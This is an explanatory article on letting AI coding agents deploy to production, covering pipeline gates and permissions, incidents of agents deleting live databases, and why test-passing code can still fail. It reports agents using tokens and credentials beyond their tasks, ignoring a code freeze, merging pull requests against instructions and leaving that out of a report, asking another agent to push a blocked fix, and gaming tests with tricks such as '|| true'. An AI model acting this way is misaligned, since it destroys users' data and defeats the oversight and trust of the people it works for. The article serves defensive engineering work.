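# Letting an AI coding agent deploy to production: the risks, the review before permission is granted, and how to extend it in stages

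## How an agent's code gets from a sandbox to a live system

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs the commands and tools needed to finish a software task. Most coding agents work in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where a mistake does no lasting harm. Production means the live systems and data that users depend on. An agent has deployment permission when it can put a change into production without a person approving that particular change.

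Agents already write much of the code that ends up in production. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, estimates in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude models write about 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase. Most organisations put several steps between writing code and releasing it.

### One change, step by step

Take a small repair. Something is wrong with an online shop's checkout page, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix it.

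The agent starts in its sandbox, where it reads the relevant code, edits a few files, runs the tests and edits again until they pass. At Anthropic, the sandbox is a remote virtual machine that can send data only to approved destinations. The agent then opens a pull request (Meta calls it a diff), which submits the proposed change for checking before it joins the main code. The change sits on a branch, a separate version of the code, so nothing customers use has changed yet.

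The change must then pass the required checks, which are automated test runs, before it can merge or deploy. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes these checks at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a team of three engineers building credit-analysis software. The company's one required check covers static analysis (inspecting the code without running it), the test suite and a trial of database changes. Another test, which covers the rules on who may see which rows of data, runs only after the merge. It can raise an alarm, but it is not a gate on merging (engineers use "gate" for any point that stops a change unless it meets stated conditions).

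Someone then reviews the change and approves it. At Bashi AI, the approval has to come from an account other than the author's. GitHub, which hosts the code, enforces this on its servers through branch protection, a set of rules on who and what must approve a change before it enters a given branch.

Merging a pull request adds the change to the main code, and in many teams it also starts a deployment. At Bashi AI, changes collect on a branch called main until the team releases them by merging another pull request into a branch called production. Of the 786 pull requests the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, five were releases.

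A build system turns the merged code into an artifact, the packaged program that servers run. Engineers at ResortPass, which sells hotel day passes, build one artifact for staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, and another for production. Both come from the same version of the code, but customers get a different package from the one that ran on staging.

Deployment puts the artifact on the live servers. ResortPass deploys on a schedule. Each scheduled run to staging records the version it deploys, and the production run uses only recorded versions. Engineers can also deploy a branch to staging by hand, but that leaves no record, so an experiment can't reach customers this way. A merged change takes about one to five days to reach production. It takes longest if it just misses Wednesday's run and waits on staging over the weekend.

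Then a person or monitoring software has to watch the live system. Some teams begin with a canary release, which sends the new version to a small share of users. If the checkout repair is faulty, a revert undoes the change in the code, and a rollback returns the running system to an earlier version.

### Six powers that "deploying" can include

A team that decides to "let the agent deploy" may be granting any of the following powers. It can grant each without the others.

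| Power | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Proposing | Write a change and open a pull request |
| Approving | Give an approval that counts towards branch protection |
| Merging | Add a proposed change to the main code |
| Starting a deployment | Send a merged version to production |
| Holding production credentials | Use a password, key or token to act on live systems or data |
| Changing the rules | Alter the required checks, approval rules or deployment settings |

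According to GitHub, its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can propose changes by pushing code to a single branch. It cannot mark its own draft pull request as ready for review, approve a pull request, or merge one. The person who requested the change cannot approve the pull request either.

Something close to this was normal in 2025. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools, nearly all from the middle half of that year. For three of the tools (Cursor, Devin and Copilot), agents initiated at least 96% of the pull requests, but automation authorised the merge in fewer than 0.1%. The human share is probably overstated because they identified agents by account type and name. An agent working through a developer's own account, as every agent at Bashi AI did, would have counted as a person.

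GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that lets the review agent's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The setting does not let the agent merge pull requests. It is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths.

**Merging.** An agent session at Bashi AI ran a script that went through a list of pull requests, merging each one after confirming its approval and waiting for the required check. An agent with only this power can choose only when an approved change is merged. Many of Bashi AI's agents could do more because they used Manji's account, which could also approve changes and turn off branch protection.

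The difference between merging a change and starting a deployment depends on the set-up. At Bashi AI, a push to the production branch deploys automatically, so anyone who can merge into that branch can deploy. ResortPass deploys on a timetable, so a merged change goes out with a later run unless somebody intervenes. A team could instead let an agent start deployments, but only of versions that people have already approved.

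An agent can hold production credentials that are too narrow to let it deploy. When an alert fires at Anthropic, an agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix. Its account can read those logs, write documents and post in company channels, but cannot deploy. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, this agent messaged another Claude instance on its own initiative and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that an agent's permissions include its access to other agents.

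The checks can also give an agent's code access to credentials. The automated workflows that test a pull request may have access to tokens and secrets, so by default they do not run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement, as GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Turning it off gives the agent faster feedback but, depending on the configuration, can also let code nobody has read run with access to working credentials.

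Much of a pipeline's configuration sits in files alongside the code, so an agent that can only propose changes can still propose changes to the pipeline's gates. GitHub advises reviewers to be especially alert to edits of workflow files, but merge rates give little sign that they are. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that the odds of a merge were 1.21 times higher for agents' pull requests that left the pipeline configuration alone, which he interprets as slightly closer scrutiny of those that changed it. For Copilot the pattern was reversed, with maintainers merging 59% of its pull requests that changed the configuration and 41% of those that didn't.

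An agent told not to use a permission still has it. On 19 August 2026, a Bashi AI agent instructed to research and report but take no action merged two pull requests. Manji's team learned of the merges from a routine query because the agent's report left them out.

### How much authority agents have now

*From Assistance to Agency*, a short vision paper from May 2026, is the most direct attempt to survey agents in build-and-deploy pipelines. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) examined a selection of research prototypes and publicly documented commercial products, and they state that the paper is not a systematic literature review. They divide an agent's authority into data-plane authority, which covers local actions within one run of the pipeline, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test, and control-plane authority, which covers changes to the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies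 and approval gates.

The agents in the sample worked almost entirely on the data plane. A typical prototype, Repairnator, monitors for failed builds, writes patches and submits them as pull requests for people to review. Products from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google also left people to decide whether to merge. No system in the sample could change a deployment policy, an approval gate or a rollback threshold without human approval. Safety depended on human review and these deployment controls, because none of the agents had formally verified behaviour or built-in constraints that would hold without them.

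This is good evidence about how vendors described their products in early 2026, but weaker evidence about what agents do in practice. Barnes and colleagues concede that vendors' documentation may be incomplete or shaped by marketing, and a team can give an agent far more authority than the documentation describes. Manji's records from the following months show agent sessions approving pull requests, merging them and changing branch protection, all through an ordinary administrator's account. GitHub also introduced its approving reviewer after the survey.

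Barnes and colleagues argue that the central problem is "authority transfer", their term for delegating operational decisions to agents under specified limits and with some means of recourse. They consider this more important than making agents better at repairs. They worry about gradual escalation, in which an agent allowed to write patches later gets permission to edit workflow files, and then to adjust deployment thresholds. Each step looks reasonable when the team takes it, but after enough of them people no longer control what gets released.

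The incidents at Bashi AI and Anthropic fit this argument, since both arose from what the agent was able to do, regardless of the quality of its code. But the paper has no outcome data showing that authority matters more than competence, and an agent with carefully limited authority can still write a bad change that a reviewer approves. Neither plane covers an agent that approves, merges or deploys under existing rules, because these actions go beyond a local repair but don't change policy. A team considering deployment permission has to make decisions about these powers.

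### Why teams want to grant the permission

Teams mostly want to let agents deploy to production because code now arrives faster than people can review and release it. Anthropic merged around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September (Anthropic, 2026). At the software company Honeycomb, merges to the main codebase on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026.

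Much of this extra code never turns into releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180% but the number of releases by only 30% (cited in Bhati, 2026, *Beyond Code Generation*). Bhati attributes the gap to review, integration, testing and release not speeding up to match.

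The most visible wait is for review. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the team began working under its review rule, although Manji cautions that several other things changed in the same weeks. Anthropic's Claude Code team, which makes the company's coding agent, now aims for the least human review time that does not increase reverts or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026).

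Another reason to let an agent deploy is to repair outages at night. An agent like Anthropic's incident responder may have a fix ready within minutes of an alert, but the outage continues if nobody is awake to approve it.

None of this shows that removing a gate is safe. Bhati also cites Google's 2025 DORA study of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which associated greater use of AI with higher delivery throughput and less stable delivery. This correlation doesn't establish whether AI caused the instability, but a team that wants faster delivery should expect questions about stability.

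### Through the pipeline or around it

The checkout repair can reach customers by two routes. One is the pipeline, which applies whatever gates the team has set up, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

The other route needs only a production credential. Its holder can log in to the server and edit files, run a command against the live database, or delete a machine through the cloud provider's controls. Branch protection doesn't prevent any of this, because the changes never enter a branch. Caimito Agile Life's *Your Coding Agent Is Not a Deployment Pipeline* (2026) includes an illustrative example by the consultant Stephan Schwab. A shop owner's assistant fixes a small checkout problem by changing files on the server and announces success. The home page loads, but customers still cannot place an order. In a pipeline, a required check that placed a test order could have stopped the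 change, and the previous artifact would have been available to restore. Editing files directly on the server may overwrite the only working copy.

On the direct route, protection depends on what the credential permits and on any safeguards in the system it gives access to. Anthropic's incident agent can read production logs but cannot change anything in production. If an agent can read a file containing a key with full rights to the database, it can use that key to change or delete data, even without permission to deploy.

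## How agents with live credentials have destroyed data and services

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent found a key of this kind and used it to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Similar incidents happened at Replit in July 2025, at Amazon in December 2025 and on a developer's personal website in July 2026. According to the published accounts, each agent acted directly on a live system rather than through a pipeline, using access that somebody had given it or left within its reach.

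### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about thirty hours after the deletion, before he knew whether the data could be recovered. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

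The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it commands. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

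When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This answer, which headlines called a confession, fits the events, but it is weak evidence of what led to the command because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards.

Railway kept its ordinary volume backups in the volume itself, and the newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

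Railway recovered the deleted data, though much of the coverage was written before it did. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's post of 27 April announcing the recovery. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data again. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th, and both Crane's account and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* support the 24th.

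Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that every token is "effectively root", meaning it can be used to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace, project or environment, though he conceded that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. As he describes them, these tokens limit where the holder can act but not which operations it can perform. Even a token limited to PocketOS's production environment and meant only for managing domains might therefore have allowed its holder to delete the production volume.

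A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion would most clearly have prevented the loss. Railway already applied one to volumes deleted through its dashboard, but its API deleted them at once. With the same delay on the API, PocketOS could have undone the deletion as soon as somebody noticed it. Railway added the delay to the API that week.

### Replit: one database for development and for real data

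Replit's agent already had the credential it needed. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. By SaaStr's account, he had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran some database queries that returned nothing, then ran a destructive command.

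heise online's *Artificial intelligence* identifies the command as `npm run db:push`. Each project defines that shortcut for itself. It usually makes a database match the structure described in the code, which can mean deleting data that no longer fits. Developers use such commands freely on test databases. SaaStr's team had not realised that the preview version of the app and the real one used the same database, so any command the agent ran on one also affected the other. The deletion removed 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

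Most of what the public knows about this case comes from Lemkin. He never published his prompts, as The Stack pointed out, so nobody else can check exactly what he told the agent. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data (SFist, 2025).

The data survived here as well. Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July. The next day he wrote that Replit's rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data manually, but he credited the rollback in his own post.

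He nearly didn't try a rollback, because the agent had told him that it was impossible and that every version of the database had been destroyed. SaaStr's account calls this a lie, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model without that information can give a false answer without any aim to deceive. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback and said that it covered database changes. After a deletion, an operator should ask the hosting provider about recovery before believing what the agent says.

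A separate production database, with no credential for it in the agent's workspace, would have prevented this incident. Replit introduced that separation within days, and its documentation now states that its agent cannot modify the production database. However, when a user publishes the app, Replit applies any structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted columns and tables. An agent could still cause data loss this way, although the user now has a chance to notice before publishing.

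### The July 2026 case: production in place of a scratch database

A year later, a developer chose a similar arrangement for a personal website. The fullest account is *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that draws on the developer's Reddit post. While reworking the site's comparison pages, the developer connected Claude Opus 5, running in the ultracode mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, directly to the production database at the hosting company Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure and content.

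The damage came from `prisma migrate diff`, a harmless-looking command that compares two versions of a database's structure. It belongs to Prisma, a tool that developers use to manage databases. The comparison may need a shadow database, which is a scratch database where Prisma replays the project's past structural changes. Will Madden of Prisma (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because a shadow database should never hold anything of value. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address.

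Prisma emptied the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of files. The reset affected all 22 tables, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 records of software tools. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared entirely because the outdated files had never contained them. This happened within about ten minutes of the start of the session. The agent then stopped work and told the developer, unprompted, that it had destroyed the database.

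Backups covered part of the loss, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July. One of the three reports attached to that entry puts it in early August, which must be wrong because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July.

Prisma had tried to prevent accidents like this, but a list of forbidden commands protects only against the dangers its author thought of. Its *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* had announced that the tool would detect common coding agents and require explicit confirmation before they ran `prisma migrate reset`, which drops and recreates a database. The July agent ran a different command and got the same result because of one wrong setting.

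Giving the agent a test copy of the database and no address or password for the real one would have prevented the loss. A read-only account would also have protected the data, but the agent could not have made the repairs the developer wanted.

### Kiro and the outage of AWS Cost Explorer

The Amazon case is the hardest to reconstruct because nobody involved has published a first-hand technical account. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending. Four people familiar with the matter described it to the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays that report second-hand. Amazon has responded in several public statements.

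According to the newspaper, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Neither side has said what fault Kiro was trying to repair or which command it ran, and nobody has reported data loss. Kiro had the engineer's permissions because AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, though such a change would normally require it.

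A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The Stack quotes the company as saying the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon says the event was extremely limited, affected one service in one region (in mainland China, according to a statement to The Decoder) and led to no customer inquiries.

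These accounts agree more than their tone suggests. If the engineer's role was too broad and Kiro inherited it, that misconfiguration allowed Kiro to delete the environment. The employees complained that people let Kiro act alone, not that it bypassed a safeguard. Amazon's public rebuttal does not mention the deletion, but Amazon has not denied that Kiro did it.

People disagree about whether the use of AI mattered. Amazon called it a coincidence and argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage. The role would indeed have let a person delete the environment, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

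The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Several employees told the newspaper that it involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something failed internally and customers never noticed.

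Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. So either somebody had changed that setting and nobody saw a request, or somebody saw the request and approved the deletion. Amazon has not said which, and the difference matters to anyone relying on such prompts.

Amazon says that a role with only the expected permissions would have prevented the outage. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

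### The shared mechanism

Four weaknesses recur in these incidents, though not every incident shows all of them.

| Incident | Access wider than the task | Mistake about the environment | Confirmation before the command | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent building the app could change real data | SaaStr's team thought preview had its own database | None; only a written freeze | Rollback worked |
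| Kiro, December 2025 | Engineer's role was broader than expected | None reported | No second approval; unclear whether Kiro asked the engineer | No data loss reported |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Token for web domains could delete storage | Agent apparently took the volume for a staging one | None | Ordinary backups went with the volume; off-site copies survived |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Agent had full access to production | Agent gave the production address as the scratch database | None | Partial backups survived |

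Excessive access is the only factor that appears in all four cases. It also matters most, because if a credential doesn't permit deleting production data, the database rejects the command whatever the reason for it, including when the agent has misread its surroundings or a person has misinformed it.

Abdelwahab argues that agents, unlike people, often can't tell staging from production. The incidents only partly support this, because people also make mistakes about their environments, and an agent can carry out a mistake before the person has time to notice it. SaaStr's people didn't know that their two environments shared a database. In a case Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. A set-up mistake on his new laptop left the automation unable to tell real systems from disposable ones, and it erased the live network,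 the services and a database with years of course records.

Requiring confirmation is weaker protection than it seems, because an agent can often give the confirmation itself. Madden cites a case in which an agent dropped 87 tables after encountering a warning about a database's structure. The project's settings file pointed to production, and the tool did not check for this. He notes that when such tools block an automated run, their error messages often include the option that overrides the block, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to finish a task has a strong incentive to use that option.

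Crane therefore wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, does not meet that requirement, because an agent can type it too. A code sent to a person's phone would be safer, as long as the agent cannot read the phone's messages.

Written instructions are weaker still. Crane says PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's prompt both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands without a request, and Lemkin's freeze was also an instruction. Crane also cites a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" to Cursor in December 2025, after which the agent acknowledged the message and ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the feature meant to enforce the restriction.

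The backup failures were less complete than the first reports suggested. PocketOS lost its ordinary backups when the volume was deleted, and in Grigorev's case the agent deleted the recovery snapshots along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. But Railway had off-site copies, and AWS's support staff helped Grigorev restore his data. Neither owner could recover his data without the provider's help. Crane waited about three days, and for the first thirty hours he had no assurance that recovery was possible.

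The companies involved tend to blame something other than their own product, or a flaw in it that they have since fixed. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames access controls. Madden, who calls these disasters "tool failures", is introducing a new version of Prisma that has no reset command and no shadow database. Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and had contacted lawyers when he wrote. Madden is right that better tools help, since Prisma's new design would have prevented the July wipe, but he concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the database's credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. In the longer term, he proposes a service that makes structural changes on the agent's behalf, so that neither the agent nor the developer needs the power to alter production directly.

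### Relying on the model to recognise production

The two database cases from 2026 give little support to the idea that a more capable model will notice when it is about to damage a real system. Crane stressed that PocketOS was running what he considered the industry's most capable model, yet the agent's own explanation was that it had guessed instead of checking. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, the developer in the July case complained that "dumb" models had worked on the same project without ever wiping the database.

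The PocketOS agent had little warning at the last step. Its request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and Railway's API handled staging and production the same way. The July agent recognised what it had affected, but according to Antipov, it first reported possible damage some minutes after the command.

In both cases, the agent sent a destructive command to production without first establishing what it would affect, so teams can't rely on a strong model's judgement as a safeguard. Two cases can't show how often coding agents mistake production for a test system, and one developer's better results with other models aren't a fair comparison.

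The team therefore has to separate staging from production in the network and the credentials. An agent in staging should have no credentials that work in production, and its sandbox should have no network connection to production systems. Telling the agent which environment it is in may still prevent some mistakes, but the team should plan for the agent or the label being wrong.

### What collections of incidents can show

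All these cases became public because somebody posted about them or talked to a newspaper. Collections of incidents start from the same kind of material. The AI Incident Database's editors assemble entries from submissions by the public. The database lists events that closely resemble a known incident as variants of it, so the number of entries is not the number of events.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss to the deletion. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again, with gaps in their records. The summary also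 does not mention the later recovery.

Security companies also compile cases, including Cyera, a data-security company that has collected 188. A long list of disasters helps such companies sell their products, which is a reason to check how Cyera chose and counted its cases, though it doesn't make any particular case false.

None of these collections can be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't record how many times agents worked with production access, including the times nothing went wrong. The count of failures is also unreliable, since a company that quietly restores its data has little reason to tell anyone, while a dramatic story may appear in dozens of articles. If the use of agents grew tenfold in a year and the number of reported incidents doubled, the list would look more alarming even though the average session had become safer.

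Collections of incidents are more useful for showing teams which failures to test for. Based on the PocketOS case, for example, a team can search every file its agent can read for tokens, then check what each token can delete.

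## Why code that passes every test in the sandbox can still fail in production

The agents at PocketOS and Replit caused damage by acting directly on live systems. An agent's change can also pass every required check in the pipeline and still break the service, because tests run code under conditions set up in advance, which differ from those in production.

### What the sandbox leaves out

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's checkout page has passed all its tests. Any of these differences could still make the repair fail:

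| Difference | In the sandbox | What can happen in production |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few tidy, invented customers | An old account has no postcode, so the new address check rejects the order |
| Load | One order at a time | Two people buy the last item at the same moment, and the shop charges both |
| Configuration | Test settings | Nobody has added a new setting to the live servers, so the checkout won't start |
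| Permissions | An account that can do anything | The live account cannot write to a table the repair needs |
| Other services | A stand-in for the payment provider that replies at once | The real provider takes 20 seconds, and the code sends the charge again |
| Versions | Only the new version | Half the servers still run the old version, which cannot read orders saved by the new one |

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns reviewers about similar faults. A permission check may be missing from a path through the code that no test covers. A race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, may appear only at scale.

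Code written by people fails in these ways too. But an engineer who has worked on the shop for years may remember that the payment provider slows down every December. An agent has that history only if somebody has written it down where the agent can read it.

A team can make the sandbox more realistic, but an exact copy of production would give the agent customers' personal data and working credentials, which creates the risks described in the previous section. Invented or disguised data is safer, but it may lack the unusual records that make code fail.

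### A migration that locks the orders table

A database migration is a scripted change to a database's structure. Suppose the checkout page is slow because the database has to read the whole orders table to find each customer's past orders by email address. The agent writes a migration to add an index, which works like the index of a book. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the command is `CREATE INDEX orders_email ON orders (email);`.

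The orders table in the test database is empty, so the command finishes in milliseconds and every test passes. The command is also correct, so a reviewer could easily approve it.

The live table has 200 million rows, and building the index takes perhaps ten minutes. While PostgreSQL builds an index this way, users can read the table, but writes, including new orders, have to wait. If the shop normally takes 20 orders a second, about 12,000 orders would arrive during those ten minutes.

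The rest of the site fails much sooner. The shop's software is limited to, say, 100 database connections, and each waiting order holds one. After five seconds the waiting orders have taken all 100, and pages that only read from the database fail too because they can't get a connection. Reverting the merge doesn't help, because the command is already running inside the database and an engineer has to cancel it there.

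PostgreSQL has a safer command, `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, which allows writes while it builds the index. It takes longer, and if it fails, it can leave an unusable index that somebody must remove. It also cannot run inside a transaction, a group of commands that succeed or fail together. Some migration tools put every migration in a transaction by default, so the agent may have to change that setting.

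A trial of database changes, like the one in Bashi AI's required check, can show that a migration's commands run. It would reveal this fault only if the trial database had about as many rows as the live one and orders kept arriving during the migration. An easier option is a required check that rejects any migration that adds an index to an existing table without `CONCURRENTLY`. That catches this mistake every time, but someone on the team has to know about the mistake before the check can be added.

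A quick migration can cause failures too. Renaming the column `email` to `customer_email` takes almost no time even on a huge table, but during the release, servers still running the old version query `email` and get an error. Engineers avoid this by adding the new column, having the code write to both, copying the old values across, and removing the old column only when no running version uses it.

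### When the agent writes its own tests

Suppose the shop's owner asks for a 10% discount on orders over £100, meaning the price of the goods. The agent assumes that delivery counts towards the £100, writes the code that way, and then writes a test in which £95 of goods and £8 of delivery earn the discount. The test passes because it relies on the same wrong assumption as the code.

Tests often replace a real service with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. If the agent writes the mock, it behaves the way the agent expects the service to behave, so the tests can pass even if the real service behaves differently. Salesforce's *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed* reports that telling an agent not to use mocks worked only some of the time. The engineers solved the problem with an automated check that failed the build whenever a mock appeared.

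Having an agent write more tests doesn't seem to help much. Bhati cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. The agents wrote tests about as often on the tasks they failed as on those they solved. Many of the tests served more to show the agent what the code did than to catch later faults. Asking agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change the results.

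Filtering the generated tests gives better results. Meta's TestGen-LLM, which Bhati also describes, generates tests and discards those that fail objective checks. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated test cases built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage, the share of code that the tests run. Across Meta's wider trials, engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations. But a filter that keeps only tests the existing code passes will discard any test that exposes an existing bug.

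GitHub advises reviewers to require a new test that fails on the code from before the change. This shows that the test can detect the fault the agent was asked to fix. The check wouldn't have caught the discount mistake, because the agent's wrong test would also have failed before the discount existed. To catch that mistake, somebody has to work out the expected result from the owner's request without relying on the agent's code. A second AI model can do this, but it may misread an ambiguous request in the same way the agent did.

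An agent rewarded for passing tests may also find ways to pass them without doing the work. GitHub's guide reports that some agents remove failing tests, skip checks, or add `|| true` to a test command, which makes the pipeline treat a failure as a success. An agent could also write code that returns the right answer only for the inputs in the test. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking. Bhati reports that it occurred in 13.8% of runs in SWE-Marathon, a 2026 benchmark of very long software tasks. Those runs averaged 27.2 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), so the rate may be quite different for a small repair. Keeping some tests where the agent cannot read or edit them makes both kinds of shortcut harder.

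### Test-passing changes that maintainers would reject

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied how many agent-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests would satisfy the code's maintainers. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

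The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR used that figure as its baseline. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' test-passing changes. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the benchmark than in the maintainers' reviews.

Some of the rejections were about style or the project's coding standards, so it doesn't follow that half of the changes would have caused an outage. In other cases, the maintainer found that the change did not solve the problem or broke other code, and those rejections matter most for deployment. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date.

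*SWE-Gate* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark that adds reviewers' requirements to the usual tests. GPT-5.5, a later model, passed the tests on 74.9% of tasks but met the reviewers' requirements as well on only 52.8%. So about three in ten of its test-passing changes broke at least one requirement. One group of requirements covers closing connections and files after use. Code that leaves connections open can pass a short test but use up every available connection after a few days in production.

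Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark developed with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to measure whether they would merge a model's code. Cognition sells a coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the hardest subset in June 2026, at 13.4%, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). That figure applies only to the hardest tasks in a benchmark designed to be difficult, so Hyrax's headline, "86.6% of AI PRs Fail the Merge Bar", is too broad. Newer models have also been released since then.

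Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from an open-source pull request are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, and an agent that alters the test may occasionally be right to do so. Someone other than the agent should decide whether the test needs to change.

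### The reliability gate ladder

A benchmark usually begins with a clearly stated task and ends when hidden tests pass. Bhati's "reliability gate ladder", published in September 2026, is a way of describing how much further a production change has to go. It treats reliability as evidence that builds up as a change passes successive gates. Bhati presents it as a framework for thinking about the problem, and expects organisations to choose different gates. The ones discussed in the paper provide several kinds of evidence that a benchmark score does not:

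| Gate | What it adds to a benchmark score |
|---|---|
| The team's own tests | Evidence about this system and this change |
| Static analysis, dependency and secret scans | Known security faults and exposed credentials, which ordinary tests may never trigger |
| Review by the code's owner | Whether the change does what the team wanted and fits the rest of the system |
| Canary release | How the new version behaves with real users, before everyone gets it |
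| Monitoring in production | Whether it keeps working, and whether it helped |

Bhati also proposes counting output in "production-qualified changes". A change gets a 1 for each required gate it passes and a 0 for each it fails, and its score is the product of these numbers. A payment change that passes four gates but fails the security scan scores 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, however many tests it passes. A documentation fix may need only one or two gates.

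The formula does not show whether the gates are independent. Suppose two gates each miss one faulty change in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one in a hundred will get past both. If both depend on the same misunderstanding, they can miss the same one in ten, and the second gate adds nothing. This can happen when the same agent writes the code, the tests and the review.

Gates can also pass changes on poor evidence. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) argues that neither a passing test log nor a review by an agent amounts to an authorised release, and notes that a file can be present but malformed. A gate that checks only whether a test report exists will accept an empty one.

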